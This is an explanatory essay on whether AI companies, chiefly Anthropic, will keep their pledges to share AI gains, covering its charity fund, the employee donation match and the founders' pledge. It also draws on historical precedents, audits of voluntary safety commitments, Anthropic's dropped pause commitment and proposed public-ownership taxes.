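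An LLC's flexibility has some value. A charity can send cash to people in poverty, as the nonprofit GiveDirectly does, but it would have trouble justifying payments to everyone who had lost a well-paid job to AI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, agreed that an LLC can make payments a charity can't, but said such spending falls into a "gray area" because it is harder to tell how the public benefits. He described the announcement as "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act.

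Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening. He advised Anthropic to support existing, effective nonprofits and avoid the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors, who assumed that success in business had taught them how to give. Gary Marcus, a longtime AI researcher and industry critic, accused the company of "playing games" by seeking public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

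Marcus is right about the control. Anthropic has promised more detail, so it is too early to say that it is resisting disclosure. But its need for flexibility explains only why it chose an LLC, not why it didn't voluntarily adopt the rules that bind a foundation. It could have promised to pay out 5 percent a year and publish every grant, and still been able to pay individuals.

### Matching what employees give

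About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. For each share they pledge, the company adds three for longer-serving employees and one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and the company would add $53 billion. That averages 2.3 added shares per pledged share, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30.

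Suppose Emil, an early employee, puts 1,000 shares into a donor-advised fund and Anthropic adds 3,000. At $83 a share, the account is worth $332,000. The charity that runs the fund now owns all 4,000 shares. Emil can recommend where the money goes, but neither he nor Anthropic can take it back. That makes the donation much firmer than a promise, like the shares that Ana could hand over in her company's first week.

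Emil's gift may still take a long time to help anyone. He already has his tax deduction and faces no deadline for making grants, so he can wait for the price to rise or for a cause he likes better. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Gilded Giving 2026* that the biggest donors prefer such intermediaries to giving directly. They estimate that taxpayers subsidize up to 73 cents of each dollar that ultra-wealthy Americans donate, and with an intermediary the public can bear that cost years before a working charity gets the money. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the head of Daffy, which offers these accounts to Anthropic's employees, expects them to give faster than earlier donors did. He has an obvious business interest in saying so, though he may also have good knowledge of his customers.

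Anthropic pays its match in Class N stock, which carries no vote on general matters. These shares generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a charity gets the money but little influence over the company.

Other shareholders pay for the match, because the 550 million shares dilute their holdings by about 3 percent. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable giving before the share sale. They could therefore take this cost into account.

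### The founders' 80 percent

Dario Amodei described the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay, in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." Anthropic was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the founders were closer to Ben's position than to Ana's. Their promise is therefore better evidence of what they intend than a promise like Ana's would be.

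The founders' pledge is not enforceable. The filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on the timing, amounts or recipients of their gifts. They may give to charities, their own foundations or donor-advised funds. A founder who wanted to be bound could have signed a contract like the one Founders Pledge uses, or handed over the stock, as Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder and early Anthropic investor, did with his wife, Cari Tuna. A spokesperson said the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

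Progress on the founders' pledge should be easier to measure than progress on the Giving Pledge, where people disagree about what half of a growing fortune means. According to Sataua, the founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, and 80 percent of that is 1.35 billion regardless of the share price. Directors and senior executives of listed American companies must report gifts of their company's stock within two business days. These reports will show when founders give shares away, but a transfer to a founder's own foundation will also count as a gift. The pledge's wording also doesn't settle what a founder owes after selling shares and keeping the cash.

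The founders can give away most of their stock without losing control of the company. Each founder keeps a say in voting the special 50.1 percent share while holding at least 2 percent of the ordinary shares he or she held at the offering, so a founder could donate 98 percent of those shares and still help elect three directors. This removes a common reason for founders to delay giving, but it also means that outsiders' influence over Anthropic won't grow much as the founders donate.

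### What charities have received so far

No payment from the Public Benefit Fund is known, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for one. In November the company pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits. The first $500,000 went to four recipients, including a food bank and a winter shelter. A spokesperson said this money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help them use AI.

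Most of the promised stock can't be transferred yet. A *lockup* is an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a time after a company goes public. For most holders of Anthropic stock, it lasts up to 180 days, until May 17, 2027, but could end earlier, after the company reports first-quarter results. Many employees can't give away most of their shares before then either. The founders' lockup lasts up to a year, until November 18, 2027, but may end earlier, after third-quarter results. They can expect to be able to transfer some of their shares after about 180 days.

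Some charities are already spending money to prepare for a possible boom in donations. GiveDirectly sends its cash by mobile phone, and this year it raised investment for a supply chain that could deliver many more phones to poor households, although none of Anthropic's three promises names it as a recipient.

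## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

Some of the older promises held and others didn't. If AI developers made their promises under the conditions that worked before, perhaps they would keep them too. This argument from precedent depends on five claims:

1. People and companies kept past promises when an outsider had leverage over them, when they had already handed over the asset, when others could see whether they were complying, or when keeping the promise benefited them.
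2. Someone can put AI developers in the same position.
3. AI developers keep at least some promises that nobody can enforce.
4. What worked for millions of dollars also works for trillions, even when the recipients are everyone on earth.
5. Promises add to taxes and laws instead of replacing them.

### Did these cases become famous because they succeeded?

The historical cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often people keep such promises. People know about Merck's river blindness drug because Merck has given it away for almost forty years. A company that promised part of its profits in 1970 and had forgotten the promise by 1975 probably left little for a historian to find.

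The precedents can also mislead about what makes a promise hold. Breaking an enforceable promise often leads to a lawsuit, which leaves a record, while breaking an unenforceable one tends to leave none. Suppose companies make 100 enforceable promises and keep 80, and make 100 unenforceable ones and keep 40. Suppose also that historians hear about half of the kept promises of both kinds and half of the broken enforceable ones, but only a tenth of the broken unenforceable ones. They would know of 50 enforceable promises, 40 of them kept, and 26 unenforceable ones, 20 of them kept. The two kinds would seem to be kept at nearly the same rate, 80 and 77 percent, although companies actually kept enforceable promises twice as often.

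Other biases make binding promises look better than they are. People who intend to pay are more willing to bind themselves. Chuck Feeney, for example, might have given away his whole fortune even if he had kept the shares in his own name. In hindsight, almost any kept promise also turns out to have benefited the promiser if goodwill counts as a benefit.

Cases in which the conditions changed but the promiser stayed the same are better evidence. Eli Lilly accepted the University of Toronto's testing of its insulin until the basic patents expired. Celera restricted its human genome data until free data had made its own nearly worthless. Germany's research ministry exempted its human sequencing laboratories from its own data policy after foreign funders threatened to exclude them. Sincerity can't easily explain these changes, so they support the claims about leverage and self-interest. The claim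 about visibility has weaker support, since almost no company has paid into the Cali Fund even though its website shows who has.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry allows a comparison that single cases can't, because a large group of its companies made a promise and a larger group didn't. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a program called Responsible Care. All members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. A board member called the association's approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Members graded themselves, and the association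 had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 factories reported to the US government, weighting each chemical by how poisonous it was. For each factory, they estimated normal emissions for its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that level.

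Members were dirtier than comparable companies in 1990, when the program was new, and they improved more slowly afterward. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to real progress while falling behind its competitors.

The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, though that method could detect little because few companies joined or left the program. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. Still, King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made a company cleaner.

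Joining did have a financial benefit. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that after the program began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of the others. Companies got this benefit by belonging to the program, whether or not they followed its codes. Making a promise can therefore benefit a company without giving it any reason to keep the promise.

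The American nuclear power industry also regulated itself, apparently with more success. Its association could pass its findings to the government's nuclear regulator and did so twice. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders," though they warn against generalizing from one industry. Responsible Care later added outside inspections and a system for disciplining members. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King says these changes seem to have helped. He also credits his own research with prompting them, so he isn't a neutral judge.

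### Who could play the genome funders' part?

The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could insist on daily data release because they paid for most of the human sequencing, controlled future funding, and wanted the data to be public. No one meets all three of these conditions in relation to an AI developer.

Governments come closest to being able to enforce these promises. The attorneys general of Delaware and California got safety conditions from OpenAI because the company needed them not to object to its restructuring. California can also fine large AI developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published safety frameworks. A similar law could require any company that promises to share its gains to publish the terms and follow them. The fines would have to be much larger, though, because the next addition to Anthropic's fund could be worth as much as $46 billion.

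Cloud companies and chipmakers could use their contracts to require AI developers to share their gains, since developers need computers to train large models. But these suppliers earn more when developers spend money on computers than when they give it away. Some suppliers also own part of a developer. Microsoft, for example, holds roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would bear part of the cost of any sharing it enforced.

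Investors used their leverage over OpenAI to get its profit cap removed. Investors accepted Anthropic's 5 percent fund, but they have no obvious reason to insist that the company's board add to it.

Employees are a more promising source of pressure because skilled AI researchers are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice, though this is his own account. A promise that attracts recruits now may also fall due years after they have left. Employees' leverage may shrink too, because AI companies are moving toward *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build more capable successors, and a company that needs fewer researchers loses less when they leave.

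Genome laboratories also kept the sequences they released, and received everyone else's in return. A company that gives away $1 billion no longer has the money, and gets nothing back when a rival does the same. AI-related investment will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, according to a projection in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), and an executive can nearly always argue that the next billion would do more good in a data center. The genome project had a defined end, but AI companies have no agreed point at which the competition ends and sharing becomes safe.

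An early transfer of ownership is the easiest for AI developers to reproduce of the conditions that worked before, because it takes no cash from the business and no outsider has to keep pressing for payment. It doesn't settle who controls the shares or how soon anyone benefits from them.

### How well AI companies keep voluntary promises

AI companies have made many voluntary promises about safety, and several groups have checked them. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including ones to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

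Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each company had published before the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

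The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which can't be right, because no company scored above two-thirds.)

A zero may mean that a company did the work but didn't publish the details, which is plausible for security. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that make neither received full marks. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Wang and colleagues found only two companies that shared nonpublic information with the government.

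Unlike Responsible Care, the White House commitments don't seem to have attracted the worst performers, since the companies that signed first scored higher than those that joined later. But the study didn't compare signers with companies that never signed, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks setting thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 had missed at least part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

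METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with frameworks and six without in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight without, apparently because it includes IBM and Samsung, which had published narrower documents.

Publishing a framework is easier than committing to anything in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, based largely on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision from every competitor would have scored 54 percent.

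This standard is deliberately demanding, and SaferAI, the researchers' organization, had helped write one of the frameworks it graded. The frameworks' wording is more revealing than their scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word.

Elon Musk's company xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. Its draft framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, left the limits out.

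These studies are only indirect evidence about promises to share money. Outsiders may never know that a company only partly followed a safety procedure, but they can easily confirm a transfer of shares. The results are therefore more worrying for loosely worded pledges, such as the one by Anthropic's founders, than for stock that has already been transferred.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

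Anthropic's commitment to pause was the AI safety promise most like an advance commitment to share a windfall, because it had a trigger and would be expensive only if the company succeeded. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023, Anthropic would have to introduce stronger safeguards if its models reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause development and deployment. The promise cost little at first, when the company's models could do little more than chat.

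On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one without this commitment (Anthropic, 2026). The company gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards needed for later models, such as security that could stop the most capable government hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

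The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version reserved this for an "extreme emergency," but a later version made the exception much broader. Anthropic didn't correct people who believed the commitment was firm.

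Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think it is better for the company to state its limits honestly than to make a promise it wouldn't follow, and they value the regular risk reports that the new policy requires. But they also note that an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, much more effectively than a report can. Mowshowitz describes harsher reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

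Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, so its promise was *rewritten*, like Buffett's, rather than abandoned. But it changed the terms alone, and by its own account it did so before its models reached the higher levels, where the promise would have been hardest to keep. Ana would also be tempted to change her promise as her company's value grew.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It will also try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

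Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. A company can evidently hold back without having promised to, and investors don't always punish it. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, so the delay shows what its managers want now but not whether they would keep an old promise that became inconvenient.

Competition is a better excuse for dropping a pause than for taking back a gift of stock. Rivals can gain ground during a pause, but putting shares into a fund doesn't slow the company down. Competition would be a more persuasive excuse for stopping yearly payments from profits than for taking back stock, because rivals that don't make such payments could spend the money on computers.

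### Trillions of dollars and eight billion recipients

Even the Novo Nordisk Foundation's yearly grants are tiny next to the Windfall Clause's main example, a $488 billion payment in a single year. That payment would be more than twice what rich countries spent on foreign aid in 2024.

Some arrangements work at any size. The value of a 5 percent shareholding rises in proportion to the company's, whether the company is worth $1 billion or $10 trillion, and Norway's oil fund already manages a sum on this scale. Reputation is a less reliable incentive when the sums are large. A chief executive in Minneapolis might give away a few million dollars to keep the respect of other executives, but few people would give away $488 billion for it. A court judgment can grow with the amount owed, but the defendant can also spend more on lawyers.

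An AI company's home government might also decide that its own citizens should come first, and object to the company sending hundreds of billions of dollars abroad.

The genome project avoided this conflict because everyone can use the same sequence at once, whereas money has to be divided. A fund that paid out $350 billion a year could give every American about $1,000 or everyone in the world about $43, which is roughly two weeks' income for a person living on $3 a day. If the fund gave more to the poorest, someone would have to decide who qualified.

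It is also unclear who would act for so many recipients. Delaware's attorney general represents the OpenAI Foundation's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity, but is elected only by voters in a state of about a million people.

### Taxes and public ownership

A tax would reach every competitor, including companies that have promised nothing, so it wouldn't drive investors toward the less generous ones. The most ambitious proposal is Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, which would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, a seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders argues that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity,"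 so the public should own part of it.

His office expects the fund to start at $7 trillion and says that paying out 5 percent a year could give every American more than $1,000. It also says the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The government would lose no money, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owned half of these companies would bear half of any fall in their value. If share prices halved, the payment would too. Fast-growing companies also rarely pay dividends large enough to cover a 5 percent payout, and if the fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year instead, it would have fewer than half of them left after 14 years.

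Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain major control over AI companies and an incentive to make sure they never fail. Giving the fund non-voting shares would address the concern about control, but Sanders wants the votes so that the commission can block harmful decisions. The incentive would remain with or without votes, and a government that depended on AI profits might hesitate to restrict a dangerous model.

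The bill also has legal and political problems. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, IANS reported. Fortune reported in June that the bill had no official cosponsors. The Trump administration is interested in public stakes too, but its officials favor different designs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts for children.

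Companies can act before politicians reach an agreement. Anthropic contributed 5 percent of its shares to its fund within months of Sanders's proposal, and it needed approval only from its own stockholders.

But a voluntary gift may also help a company avoid stricter rules. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. Responsible Care gives some reason for this suspicion. It protected share prices without making its members cleaner, and King worried that such programs could win "undue credence" with regulators.

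So far, voluntary safety frameworks seem to have encouraged AI laws more than they have prevented them. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks like those companies first wrote voluntarily. But these laws cost companies much less than a large tax would, so they don't show that companies would accept such a tax. Amodei has at least written that taxes on AI companies could fund a universal basic income, according to Quartz (2026).

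A tax can also take shares that were meant to fulfill a promise. Unless Sanders's bill exempted charities, it would cut the OpenAI Foundation's stake from 26 to 13 percent.

### Is giving on this scale undemocratic?

Sanders objects to a few rich people deciding the future of AI "with no democratic input," and the same complaint applies to their giving. The political theorist Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation exercises private power over public matters. Voters can't remove its board, but they help pay for its choices because donations are tax-deductible. AI money would make this problem much bigger. Anthropic's board could choose between treating malaria patients and supporting programmers who lose their jobs without having to consult either group.

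Reich still thinks foundations can be useful to a democracy because they can try risky, long-term ideas that politicians facing an election would avoid. An elected government also leaves out most of humanity. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, and Congress would probably spend most of an AI tax on them. A private board can treat a farmer in Malawi as generously as a voter in Ohio, though nothing requires it to.

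A company could answer much of the objection by not choosing the recipients itself. It could pay everyone the same amount, as one version of the Windfall Clause would allow, or let a randomly selected group of citizens choose them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to do this with its main gift.
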